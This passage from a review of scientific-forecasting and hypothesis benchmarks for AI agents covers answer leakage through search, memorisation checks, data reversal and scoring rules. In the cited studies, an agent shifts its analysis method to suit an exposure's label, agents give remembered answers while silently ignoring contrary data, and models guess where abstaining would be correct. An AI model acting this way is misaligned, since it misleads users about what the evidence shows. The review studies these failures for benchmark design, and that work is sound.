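*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with web search and larger models. Its benchmark, CUSP, turns 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026 into questions about whether, how and when each would happen. One question asks whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain kind of drug for the mu opioid receptor, the target of morphine, strengthens pain relief in mice without worsening the effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered that this was unlikely, but researchers had shown it by then.

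The models answered questions about 500 of these results with no search, with search limited to material from before a cutoff date, and with unrestricted search. The table gives accuracy on results published after each model's training cutoff.

| Question | Model | No search | Limited search | Unrestricted search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which method will work? (chance 25%) | GPT-5.4 | 82% | 77% | 92% |
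| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 70% | 81% |
| Will it happen? (chance 50%) | GPT-5.4 | 53% | 49% | 55% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 58% | 67% |

As with the dated graph, older material did not help on these questions, and most of the gain came from material that could include the result. Wu and colleagues call the improvement from older material the knowledge gap, and the further improvement from unrestricted access the forecasting gap. The second name is misleading where the extra access reveals the answer, because the gap then measures how much easier it is to look up a result than to predict it.

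The results from before the training cutoffs suggest that a benchmark can leak answers when it confuses two of the four dates. When GPT-5.4 was asked to date these earlier results, it scored 0.28 out of 1 with no search, 0.72 with limited search and 0.75 with unrestricted search. The limited search appears to have used the model's training cutoff as its limit instead of the date of each result. If so, a search could return the paper that the model was supposed to predict, and the "knowledge gap" for these results is largely leakage.

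GPT-5.4's score of 55% with unrestricted search is surprisingly low. Many of the false claims were true ones with a detail changed, and the model often missed the change. In one case, it found the right paper on metal catalysts but accepted a claim about particles smaller than 2 nanometres, although the abstract doesn't give that size. Benchmark makers could write false target hypotheses the same way, by changing the cell type or the direction of an effect, so that an agent that finds the source would still have to read it carefully.

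### How later facts pass a date filter

Limiting a live search engine to pages from before a certain date does not reliably exclude the answer. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this with nearly 400 questions from a forecasting platform. They limited each search to pages from before the question opened, but about a third of the pages returned contained later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page from Google gave a strong hint or the answer, and for 41%, at least one page stated the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

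They describe four ways in which later facts get through:

- Someone updates an old page. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- An old article has new material around it, such as a list of related news.
- A page has the wrong date. One that claimed a last update in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- The absence of an event reveals the answer. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that runs to 2025 without a war shows that no war began before 2024.

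*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) adds a fifth problem, which remains even if every page truly predates the cutoff. Later events appear to influence which old pages the search engine ranks highest. A search for "October 7", limited to pages from before 2022, mostly returned articles about conflict in the Middle East. A search for lung-scarring targets could likewise rank old papers on ZKD4 highest because the trial later made the gene famous.

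El Lahib and colleagues found that pages revealing the answer greatly improved a model's forecasts. They gave the model 93 yes-or-no questions and measured its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The model scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with pages that strongly hinted at or stated the answer. The effect could be smaller on a biomedical benchmark, because these questions had the worst leaks and none of the published examples concerns drug targets. But people also keep updating trial registers and gene databases, so those pages could leak later information too.

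### What each safeguard costs

Each way of keeping the answer out makes the agent's work less like a scientist's, or makes the benchmark harder to run.

| Safeguard | What can still get through | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen database | Records with the wrong date | The agent can use only what the makers collected. |
| Date filter on live search | Updated pages, wrong dates and rankings shaped by later events | The search stays realistic, but someone has to screen every page. |
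| No web access | Answers in the supplied files or the model's memory | The agent cannot read about a method or check a surprising result. |
| Unpublished data or outcomes | Very little, until someone publishes | Outsiders cannot check the ground truth, or everyone has to wait for it. |

Some benchmarks combine several of these methods. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) takes at least half of each list of search results from an archive of pages captured before the question date, and the rest from live pages that pass a screening. The archived pages cannot contain later evidence, and the live pages add sources that the archive lacks.

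*BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) applied strict controls to much newer models. Its 25 tasks come from biomedical studies first published between July and September 2026, after every tested model's stated training cutoff. The agent gets the research question and the name of a public data source, and must download and analyse the data itself. General web search is off. The literature tools return only older records, hide the source paper and remove links to later papers that cite a result. They also recheck each date, because some databases list 1 January 2026 when information is missing.

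Excluding later evidence prevents an agent from looking up a finding, but the finding may still be easy to guess. With data and tools, GPT-6 Astra matched the published finding in 94.7% of its runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 93.3%. Without either, they still matched it in 50.7% and 46.7%. When GPT-6 Sol saw only the research questions from 2,131 new papers, it reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings, but it got the direction and significance right for 83% of those in which the paper had found an effect.

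The controls will also stop working once models have training data from after September 2026, and Li and colleagues will then need new papers. They built the tasks with a partly automatic process for this reason, but it produced 25 tasks from 404,019 database records.

### Predicting results that nobody has yet

An agent can be allowed to search any source if the outcome does not exist yet. On CT Open, the platform run by Wang and colleagues, participants submit predictions before a three-month window opens, using any method and any source. The platform scores only predictions about trials whose first public results appeared during the window. Most questions are about whether patients on the treatment did significantly better than the comparison group, which is much closer to a target hypothesis than a question about whether a trial will begin.

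Before opening the platform, the team tested models on two sets of past trials. In the later set, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both got 73.7% on these questions, where guessing gives 50%. A small neural network trained on facts such as the trial's phase and size got 67.6%. The network did better than both models on whether a trial met a stated goal, with 67.8% compared with 58.2% for GPT-5 and 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.5.

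Those two models did not search the web. Wang and colleagues gave a search agent only to o3-mini and two small open models, because running it with o3-mini alone cost more than $1,000. Because the trials were in the past, the agent could open only pages with a verified date before the cutoff. For o3-mini, search raised the score on the main type of question from 71.9% to 74.0% in the later set but lowered it slightly in the earlier one. In one run, the agent found a patient's blog about a similar trial, a useful source that few makers of a frozen database would have thought to include.

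No published study appears to have tested a frontier agent with unrestricted live search on target hypotheses whose outcomes were still unknown. CT Open could host such a test for targets already in trials. A hypothesis about a target not yet tested in patients would take years to resolve, and newer models would have replaced the agent long before anyone could score its answer.

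## Separating remembered answers from answers worked out from data

Preventing an agent's tools from retrieving later evidence does not remove what the model learned in training. An agent with no internet access may still remember that BACE1 inhibitors failed and reject BACE1 as a drug target without analyzing the data. Benchmark makers therefore need ways to tell whether a verdict came from memory or from the data.

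### Memory and background knowledge

Memorisation means judging a claim from what the model saw about it in training. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) separates memorisation from generalisation and uses the value of 2¹⁰⁰ as an example. A model that gives the correct value may have seen it in training or may have learned to multiply, and the answer alone does not show which.

The same problem arises with targets. A model may have learned that ZAP70 passes on the signal from the T-cell receptor and that this signal makes T cells release interleukin-2. Any immunologist would use this background knowledge to plan a test. But if the model remembers that ZAP70 was a hit in the screen behind the benchmark, its analysis adds nothing. A thought experiment separates the two cases. If the screen had given the opposite result and the rest of the literature had stayed the same, a model that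 remembered the result would reverse its answer, while a model using background knowledge would not.

Some cases are borderline. Suppose the claim is "blocking IL17F treats psoriatic arthritis", and the agent remembers that bimekizumab, a drug that blocks both IL17F and its close relative IL17A, worked in trials for this disease. The trials come close to settling the claim but do not, because blocking IL17A alone also helps. A user who wants the best overall judgement would want the agent to consider the trials, but one who wants to know what a new data set adds would not, because they would count the trials twice, once through the agent's verdict and again when combining it with the published evidence.

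Background knowledge also cannot replace testing. *Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (2026) evaluated how well language models predict whether changing one gene alters the activity of another. When the evaluation held the second gene fixed and varied the first, the models did little better than chance. They could describe plausible biological links but could not reliably tell whether the change had an effect in the measured cells.

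Prior knowledge can also distort an agent's analysis of data. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four agents 20,000 invented patient records in which an exposure raised the risk of throat cancer. The numbers stayed the same, but the exposure was labelled "alcohol", "exposure X" or "COVID-19 vaccination". One agent, GLM-5.2, concluded that the exposure caused cancer in every alcohol run but in only 12% of the vaccine runs. It could not have remembered an answer about invented records, so its general beliefs about alcohol and vaccines must have caused the difference.

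Demanding stronger evidence for a surprising claim can be rational, but GLM-5.2 also changed its method to suit the label. In 72% of the vaccine runs and 40% of the alcohol runs, it preferred an analysis that adjusted for medical visits and medication after the exposure. This adjustment hid part of the harm. Yang then made a second set of records in which the exposure was harmless and the same adjustment made it look harmful. On the second set, GLM-5.2 preferred the adjustment in none of the vaccine runs and 20% of the alcohol runs. An analyst with a consistent view of the right method would not switch like this. GPT-5.6 Sol never preferred the adjustment in either set, and its verdicts on these records did not depend on the label.

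### An audit of 675 cancer trials

Fezzi's November 2026 audit checked forecasts of clinical trials for both leakage and memorisation. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash read the designs of 675 late-stage cancer trials, 166 of which stopped early, and estimated the chance that each would run to completion.

Whether a trial was completed is weak evidence about the drug's target, because futility or lack of efficacy was given as a reason for only 15.7% of the stopped trials in the full data set. However, Fezzi's tests for leakage and memorisation would work just as well on claims about targets.

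With the full trial records, the models' AUROCs ranged from 0.767 for DeepSeek to 0.923 for Claude. One field in those records revealed part of the outcome, because the registry gives the number of patients who actually enrolled in a finished trial. If a trial planned to enrol 400 patients and stopped after 188, the record shows 188.

Fezzi recovered the planned enrolment numbers from old versions of the records. The median ratio of actual to planned enrolment was 1.02 for completed trials and 0.47 for stopped ones. Ranking the trials by this ratio alone gave an AUROC of 0.755. Ranking them by planned enrolment, the only figure available when a trial began, gave 0.455, which is no better than guessing.

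A conventional machine-learning model relied almost entirely on this field, and its AUROC fell from 0.716 to 0.556 without it. The language models lost only 0.024 to 0.051, so most of their score came from something else.

The models probably answered partly from memory. Fezzi showed them each trial's design without the title, registry number or enrolment, and asked whether they recognised the trial. Every model claimed to recognise at least 89% of the trials, which is too many to be informative. But the models also gave the exact eight-digit registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials, which they could not have guessed from the design. When they named a definite outcome, they were correct 72% to 87% of the time.

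The models also ranked the trials almost as well from the registry number and title alone as from the whole design except enrolment, with AUROCs differing by at most 0.016. This is consistent with the models remembering the trials, but a title often names the drug and the disease, so they may also have used legitimate knowledge about similar drugs.

A common check for memorisation is whether the score holds up on the newest items. Fezzi grouped the trials by the year their results appeared in the registry. Without enrolment, Claude's AUROC was 0.915 for the oldest group and 0.886 for the newest. This stability is not evidence against memorisation, because nearly all of the newest trials had also ended before Claude's training cutoff, and Claude could name 66% of them.

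For a better test, Fezzi collected 136 trials whose final status first appeared in the registry on or after 1 December 2025, GPT-5.5's training cutoff. The table gives AUROCs without enrolment.

| Model | Training cutoff | 675 original trials | 136 newer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 0.899 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 December 2025 | 0.844 | 0.647 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | March 2026 | 0.828 | 0.590 |
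| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not stated | 0.716 | 0.574 |

Claude and GPT-5.5 still did better than chance, but the confidence intervals for the other two include 0.5. Losing access to remembered outcomes could explain the drop, but the newer trials also differ from the original ones and may be harder to forecast. In 27 of the 136 newer trials, researchers had finished collecting the main data before 2024, so some outcomes may have been public long before the registry changed.

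### Comparing models with different cutoffs

Fezzi's results suggest that Claude's later cutoff does not explain why it did better than GPT-5.5. If Claude did better because it had seen outcomes that GPT-5.5 had not, its lead should be largest on trials resolved between the two cutoffs, but Fezzi found the opposite.

| Trials | Who could have seen the outcomes | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude's lead |
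|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 resolved from December 2025 to June 2026 | Only Claude | 0.679 | 0.668 | 0.01 |
| 43 resolved from July 2026 | Neither model | 0.824 | 0.587 | 0.24 |

The difference between the two leads is evidence that Claude's lead does not come from memorised outcomes, and its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Two similar comparisons with Gemini show differences in the same direction, but their intervals include zero.

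The evidence is still thin. Only nine of the 43 latest trials stopped early, so the lead of 0.24 is probably partly luck. Training data also tend to contain little about the last few months before a cutoff, so Claude may have seen few of the 93 outcomes it could have seen. The comparison also measures only the gap between models. Both could have relied on memory for older trials, and the registry numbers they returned suggest that they did.

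Benchmark makers could apply the same checks to target claims. They could compare every input with the version that existed before the outcome was known. For example, the number of papers about a gene tends to grow after a successful trial, so a current count would reveal part of the answer. Benchmark makers could also compare models on claims resolved between the models' training cutoffs, but they would need many more than nine failures for a firm conclusion.

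### Abstracts with the opposite result

In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow a text that contradicts what they may remember. They gave three models the abstracts of 250 randomised cancer trials and asked whether each trial had met its main goal. They then removed content step by step. In a separate test, they edited the abstracts to report the opposite result, changing as little else as possible.

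| What the model saw | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Title only | 82% | 88% | 79% |
| DOI only | 67% | 63% | 63% |
| Title and abstract with the opposite result | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| The same, with the original DOI | 99% | 97% | 95% |

(A DOI is a code that identifies a publication. The last two rows count an answer as correct if it matches the edited result.)

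Always answering "positive" would have been right for 58.4% of the trials. Given only the DOI, GPT-5.2 did somewhat better, but the confidence intervals for the other two models include 58.4%. A DOI can reveal the journal, and leading journals may favour positive trials, so GPT-5.2's result does not prove that it remembered individual trials.

The scores from titles alone are more striking because few of the titles can have stated the result outright. Windisch and colleagues had to edit only 13 of the 250 titles to reverse the result. The models must have recognised some trials or guessed well from the treatment and the disease.

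Yet when the edited abstract reported the opposite result, the models nearly always gave that result, even with the original DOI attached. A model can therefore have prior knowledge of a trial and still answer from the text. But the edited abstracts stated the result in plain words, whereas an agent testing a target claim usually has to calculate it, which leaves much more room for prior knowledge to influence the answer.

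### Asking the model to name the source

Fezzi's recognition test is the simplest defence to adapt. The makers of a target benchmark could show the model a claim and a description of the data, then ask it to identify the source study. The answer should be something the model can't guess, such as the data set's accession number in a public database. The name of a leading T-cell laboratory would be weaker evidence that the model remembers the study, because it is a reasonable guess for many T-cell screens.

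A model that gives the correct number has almost certainly seen the study or a record of it, but it may still have worked out its verdict from the data. Models may also remember a result without being able to name its source. There were 178 trials, out of 675, that none of Fezzi's four models could name. Claude still had an AUROC of 0.819 on these, well above its 0.722 on the newer trials.

The test doesn't change the task, but removing every claim a model recognises would distort the benchmark, because the remaining claims would mostly concern obscure studies and little-known genes. Models do worse on less-cited screens in AssayBench, for instance, and memory is only one possible reason. It is better to keep all the claims and report separate scores for recognised and unrecognised ones.

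### Withholding the data

If an agent can reach the right answer without the data, a correct answer with the data is weak evidence that it did any analysis. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested this with 18 multiple-choice questions about published single-cell data. Three Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data, 83% with only the question and some background on the study, and still 78% with the question alone.

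A score near chance without the data is a good result for a benchmark, because any higher score with the data must then come from the data. A high score without the data is harder to interpret, because the model may remember the study, know the biology or notice that the other options are implausible. Many of these questions asked which gene marks a certain type of cell, and textbooks often contain the answer.

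A random identifier can help separate these explanations. *CGBench* (2025), a benchmark on evidence about genetic variants, replaced the papers in its prompts with their PubMed numbers, which identify papers in a medical database, and then with random PubMed numbers. If a model does better with the real number, it probably recognises the paper. If it does equally well with both, it must be using something else in the prompt, such as the name of the variant. On the most detailed classification task, performance fell without the papers, which suggests that the models had been using their text.

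Withholding all the data also removes the analysis that the benchmark is meant to test. It yields only an average score, and a score of 83% without data does not show which of the correct answers given with data came from analysis. To learn more about individual answers, Zhang and Li removed only the evidence supporting the right option from the files.

The Claude models usually gave the original answer anyway and received 77% of the available credit. In only 35% of these runs did the agent report that the data could not settle the question, and in most of those it still chose the original answer. This was partly because the agents had to pick one of the options. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", the credit fell to 31%. No agent chose this option when the evidence was present. A drug-target benchmark that allows only "supported" and "not supported" would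 encourage the same guessing.

### Hiding the gene names

Benchmark makers can also keep the data and replace the gene names with codes. Zhang and Li did this for ten of their questions, using the same codes in the data and the text. The Claude models' results changed as follows:

| | Real gene names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with the data | 94% | 91% |
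| Followed the data after the researchers reversed the result | 58% | 93% |

Without the data, the models now did little better than guessing. With the data, they did almost as well as before, so they had been able to do the analysis all along. The third row suggests that the real names had often led them to ignore the data.

If a model scores as well when codes replace gene names, it does not need to remember anything about the genes to answer the question. A large drop in score is ambiguous. In *GenoMorph* (2026), a text-only model's score fell by 39.66 percentage points when codes replaced the names of genes and other molecules in questions about disease. The codes may have prevented the model from recalling answers, but they also prevented it from using legitimate knowledge of what the genes do.

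This loss of background knowledge is the main drawback of hiding names. An immunologist who sees ZAP70 in a table knows which cells to examine and which result would be surprising, but an agent can't work out either from the label G21386. A benchmark with coded names therefore tests data analysis, but not the combination of analysis and knowledge that a drug company would want. DrugTargetWorld has the same drawback because it gives its proteins anonymous labels.

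Codes can also cause errors unrelated to science. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that correctly named the United Kingdom as the European country with the most Nobel laureates in science. When a tag replaced the word "Europe", the model answered with a made-up tag instead of a country. The model's wrong answer to a medical question, however, became right after anonymisation.

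Codes also do not always hide the source. In one of Zhang and Li's ten questions, the models recognised the study from its background and still answered correctly without data in 80% of runs. An agent might also identify some coded genes from their activity, because certain genes are very active in only one type of cell. Other columns in the files can reveal gene names, so Zhang and Li deleted every gene annotation traceable to a name.

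### Reversing the result in the data

The strongest check on a single answer is to change the data so that they support a different answer. One of Zhang and Li's questions asked which of four genes identifies endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in the human hamstring tendon. The correct answer was PECAM1, a well-known marker of these cells. Another option, PAX7, normally marks muscle stem cells.

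Zhang and Li swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so that PAX7 appeared to be active in endothelial cells and PECAM1 did not. They also made a version without PECAM1 and a control that only reordered the cells and genes and renamed the samples. For each version, they recalculated which gene was most specific to endothelial cells, to confirm that the edit had worked. The table shows the answers from 16 runs across five models.

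| Version of the data | Answer that the data support | Answers in 16 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | PECAM1 | PECAM1 in all 16 |
| New order and sample names | PECAM1 | PECAM1 in all 16 |
| PECAM1 deleted | None | PECAM1 in all 16, though three reported that the data could not settle the question |
| PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | PAX7 | PECAM1 in 11, PAX7 in 5 |

The ordinary score on this question is 100%. Zhang and Li also calculated a stricter score, evidence-grounded accuracy, which credits a run only if the agent answers the original question correctly, changes its answer or reports the problem when the evidence is removed, and gives the answer that the reversed result supports. Only three of the 16 runs qualified, all by Claude Haiku 4.5.

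Two of the five runs that chose PAX7 did not qualify, because the agent answered PECAM1 without reporting a problem when the gene was missing. It probably ruled out the other three options, which are well-known markers of other cells.

Across all 18 questions, the Claude models' accuracy fell from 95% on the ordinary score to 41% on the stricter score. Claude Sonnet 5 answered every original question correctly but got 31% on the stricter score, while the less accurate Haiku 4.5 got 56%. Haiku's lead may not mean much, because Haiku sometimes changed its answer without saying that evidence was missing. When Zhang and Li required agents to report missing evidence explicitly, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

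An agent that changes its answer to match the reversed result has used the data for that question, but its analysis may still be poor. In one genetics problem with invented data, Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a difference of 1.87 between patients and controls, when the true figure was 2.40. After Zhang and Li swapped the two groups, it answered −1.87, which matched the swap exactly, but both answers were too inaccurate to pass.

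An agent that keeps the original answer may be relying on memory or background knowledge, or it may have good reason to distrust the data. A biologist who saw PAX7 marking blood vessels would correctly suspect a labelling mistake. In another question, Sonnet 5 found a gene for light detection in the wrong type of eye cell, reported that the data looked mislabelled and gave the textbook answer. This is sensible as long as the user sees the explanation.

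But such caution explains only some of the failures. Most runs that kept the original answer did not mention a conflict. The agents also followed the data only slightly more often when the reversed result was biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of two cell types (67%, compared with 61% overall).

Reversing a result makes the data conflict with everything else known about the genes, so the test is fairest when either result would have been plausible. Swapping ZAP70 with a smell-receptor gene in a T-cell screen would mostly test whether an agent trusts an absurd table. Swapping it with another immune gene that was not a hit would be a better test, because a careful scientist could believe either result.

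The edited files also have to be free of clues. During development, one of Zhang and Li's agents discovered a swap by finding an old file name stored inside a compressed file. Zhang and Li then rewrote every version, including the original, with the same program.

When nothing in a task resembles real biology, models have little prior knowledge that could interfere with their answers. Gogleva and colleagues reversed every link in their artificial gene networks, so genes that had activated others now inhibited them. This did not significantly change how well six of the seven models predicted the results of new experiments, although later software fixes may affect this finding.

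### Using unpublished experiments

A model cannot have memorised the result of an unpublished experiment, but it could still answer a newly written question from memory if the question is about published facts. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026) compared 50 questions from a published exam guide with 50 they had written themselves. The five models' scores on the two sets differed by only 1.4 percentage points.

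The questions were too easy to show whether memorisation had helped. The models answered 97.7% correctly overall, which left little room for a difference. The new questions also tested established genetics, so a model could have learned the facts elsewhere. Similarly, a newly worded question about ZAP70 and interleukin-2 would still have an answer in the literature.

For a target claim, the experiment itself has to be new. If an agent does as well on unpublished screens as on similar published ones, memory probably contributes little to its score on the published ones. If it does worse, memory is one explanation, but the new screens may also be noisier or harder, as the newer trials in Fezzi's study may have been. A laboratory could reduce this uncertainty by running one large set of screens with the same protocol, publishing a random half and testing later models on both halves.

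An agent might guess even an unpublished result from background knowledge, so the benchmark would still need a run without the data. Keeping the results secret also prevents outsiders from checking the ground truth, and the protection against remembered answers ends early if the company that runs the model keeps the test files and trains on them.

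## Scoring the verdict and the reasons behind it

A benchmark needs a rule for scoring an agent's verdict, even when the agent could neither look up nor remember the answer. The choice of rule can change which agent ranks first. It also determines whether guessing scores higher than admitting ignorance, and whether a correct verdict counts when the agent invented the evidence for it.

### Four forms of verdict

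| Form | Example for "ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2 production" | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Two values | "Supported" | The agent can't report that the data leave the question open. |
| Three values | "Undetermined" | The third value can mean several different things. |
| Probability | 0.85 | Someone else has to decide how high is high enough. |
| Ranked list | ZAP70 in third place among 100 genes | The agent never has to reject a claim. |

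POPPER had to accept or reject each claim, the models in Fezzi's study of cancer trials gave probabilities, and AssayBench requires a ranked list. A benchmark maker can convert probabilities into a ranking, or into accept-or-reject verdicts by setting a threshold, but can't recover probabilities from a verdict of "supported" alone. Probabilities are therefore the most useful form to collect, as long as they are well calibrated, so that about 85% of claims rated 0.85 are true.

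### Two agents, four metrics, two winners

In this invented example, two agents judge the same ten claims, of which three are true and seven are false. An agent accepts a claim if its confidence in that claim is at least 0.50.

| | Agent 1's confidence | Agent 2's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Three true claims | 0.20, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 |
| Seven false claims | 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.65, 0.65, 0.55, 0.55, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 |

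| Metric | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 60% | Agent 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 71% | Agent 2 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.90 | Agent 1 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.16 | Agent 2 |

Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts. Agent 1 rejects all ten claims and gets 70%, because seven of them are false. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of true claims accepted and the share of false claims rejected. Agent 1 accepts 0% of the true claims and rejects 100% of the false ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the score expected from random guessing.

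Agent 1 has the higher AUROC because it ranked every true claim above every false one, but its confidences are far too low. Accepting every claim with a confidence above 0.12 would get all ten right, but finding that threshold requires other claims with known answers.

The Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, penalises this lack of confidence. Agent 1 scores 0.20, barely better than the 0.21 it would get by giving every claim a probability of 0.30.

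The Brier score also encourages honest probabilities. If an agent believes a claim is true with probability *p* but reports *q*, its expected score on that claim is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²,

which is lowest when *q* = *p*. Accuracy provides no such incentive, since a correct verdict earns the same credit at a confidence of 0.51 as at 0.99.

A company that wants the three best candidates from a list needs a good ranking, so it should prefer Agent 1. A team that will act on each verdict as it arrives should prefer Agent 2, although four of the seven claims that Agent 2 accepts are false. Benchmark makers can serve both by publishing each agent's confidence in every claim, so that readers can calculate any of these metrics.

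### When abstaining pays

Suppose a correct verdict earns *c* points, a wrong one loses *w* points and abstaining earns *a* points. An agent that is correct with probability *p* can expect *pc* − (1 − *p*)*w* points from answering. This is more than *a* when

*p* > (*a* + *w*) / (*c* + *w*).

With ordinary accuracy, a correct verdict earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining at any confidence above 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. It proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in the prompt and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which evaluates systems that answer from retrieved documents, deducts 4 points for each error. *Can Language Models Learn When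 to Abstain?* (2026) uses smaller point values to the same effect.

| Scheme | Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Answer if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stated threshold of 0.75 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same threshold on another scale | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same threshold with credit for abstaining | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Four-point penalty | 1 | −4 | 0 | 0.80 |
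| Nineteen-point penalty | 1 | −19 | 0 | 0.95 |

The three schemes with a threshold of 0.75 always rank agents in the same order, because each is a rescaled version of the others.

Under the last scheme, an agent that is 90% sure of each of 100 verdicts can expect 90 − 190 = −100 points from answering and 0 from abstaining. Evidence on a new target rarely justifies the 95% confidence needed to break even, so the best strategy would be to return "undetermined" nearly every time.

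A scoring scheme with only two possible verdicts can reward guessing even if it gives credit for abstaining. An agent that picks the likelier of "supported" and "not supported" should be right at least half the time. If wrong answers lose no points, guessing therefore scores at least as well on average as taking half credit for "undetermined".

A benchmark can also penalize one kind of error more than the other. Wrongly accepting a target may lead a company to waste years of work, while wrongly rejecting one of many candidates may do much less harm. With penalties of 4 points for a wrong acceptance and 1 for a wrong rejection, an agent should accept claims it considers more than 80% likely to be true, reject those below 50% and abstain in between.

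All of this assumes that the agent follows the stated rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this with short factual questions on 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. The models responded to this wording but ignored the penalty. With the line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

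Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues, who proposed the rule, tested four frontier models and found that they abstained more often as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, all four scored lower than a model that always abstains.

A high rate of "undetermined" verdicts is therefore weak evidence that an agent can identify the hypotheses it cannot judge reliably. Benchmark makers could ask for a probability and apply the threshold themselves, but this works only if the probabilities are reliable. When Moon corrected the models' self-assessments using one set of questions and applied a threshold of 0.75 to another, the results were worse than the models' own decisions in the "I abstain" format.

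### Absence of evidence and contrary evidence

A scoring scheme with only two verdicts would label both "blocking BACE1 slows Alzheimer's disease in people with symptoms" and "blocking OR4F5 slows Alzheimer's disease" as "not supported". Trials contradict the first claim, whereas the second, about a smell receptor, has probably never been tested. A company would drop the first for good but might reconsider the second if new data appeared.

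*CIViC MCP* (Schimmelpfennig, Cody and colleagues, 2026) scored the two situations separately. CIViC is a public database in which experts record what published studies show about genetic variants in cancer. The team tested GPT-5 on 100 combinations of a molecular change, a cancer and a treatment. For each combination, GPT-5 received a list of possible clinical meanings, such as sensitivity or resistance to the drug, and had to say whether the evidence for each meaning supported it, did not support it or did not exist. For high activity of the gene AREG in colorectal cancer treated with panitumumab, the right answer was "supports" for sensitivity to the drug and "no evidence" for everything else.

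| | Accuracy | Micro-F1 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.30 | 0.46 | 43 seconds |
| GPT-5 browsing the web as an agent | 0.83 | 0.91 | 425 seconds |
| GPT-5 with direct access to CIViC | 0.95 | 0.98 | 43 seconds |

(F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The "micro" version pools all the labels before calculating it.)

Without the database, GPT-5 answered "no evidence" for 65 of the 108 meanings that the database supports. It never answered that the evidence was contrary or mixed. Its errors therefore mostly went in one direction, which a single accuracy figure can't show. A table counting each verdict for each true label would have made this obvious.

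Schimmelpfennig and colleagues excluded "no evidence" from the metrics because it was by far the most common label. If only one of 20 possible meanings had any evidence, a model that answered "no evidence" every time would be 95% accurate. Under the team's rule, that model gets no credit for those answers, but a model that claims support where none exists still loses precision.

The score of 0.98 measures retrieval, because GPT-5 consulted CIViC, the same database that supplied the answer key. "No evidence" means only that CIViC has no record, so a valid study that the curators had not yet added would not count.

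A third situation, in which good studies have looked for an effect and found none, is easy to confuse with these two. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) keeps it separate by using five possible answers for the direction of a medical treatment's effect: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain and insufficient evidence. "No difference" was the correct answer to 21 of the 65 questions, and "uncertain" was correct for nine. For a target hypothesis, "no difference" would mean that a sensitive screen had ruled out a meaningful effect, and "insufficient evidence" would mean that nobody had run such a screen.

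A benchmark maker also has to decide whether "undetermined" is a verdict or an abstention. It is the correct verdict when the data cannot settle the claim, as in some scBench-Long tasks, but an abstention at best when they can. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) makes a similar distinction, with one label for when a model says the question is unanswerable for lack of information and another for when the model declines to answer in any other way.

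### Medea and the model that reads its answers

A program can grade an agent's answer when it is one word from a fixed list, as in TxBench-PP. Many agents write a report instead, and benchmark makers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's text, to work out what the report concludes.

Sui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Medea*, used one to evaluate their agent of the same name, which analyses data on gene activity and searches the literature. One set of tasks concerned synthetic lethality, in which losing two genes together kills a cell that could survive losing either one. The agent received two genes and a cell line and wrote a free-text answer. The judge then sorted the answer into one of four classes:

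- Synthetic lethality: the agent concluded that losing both genes would kill the cells.
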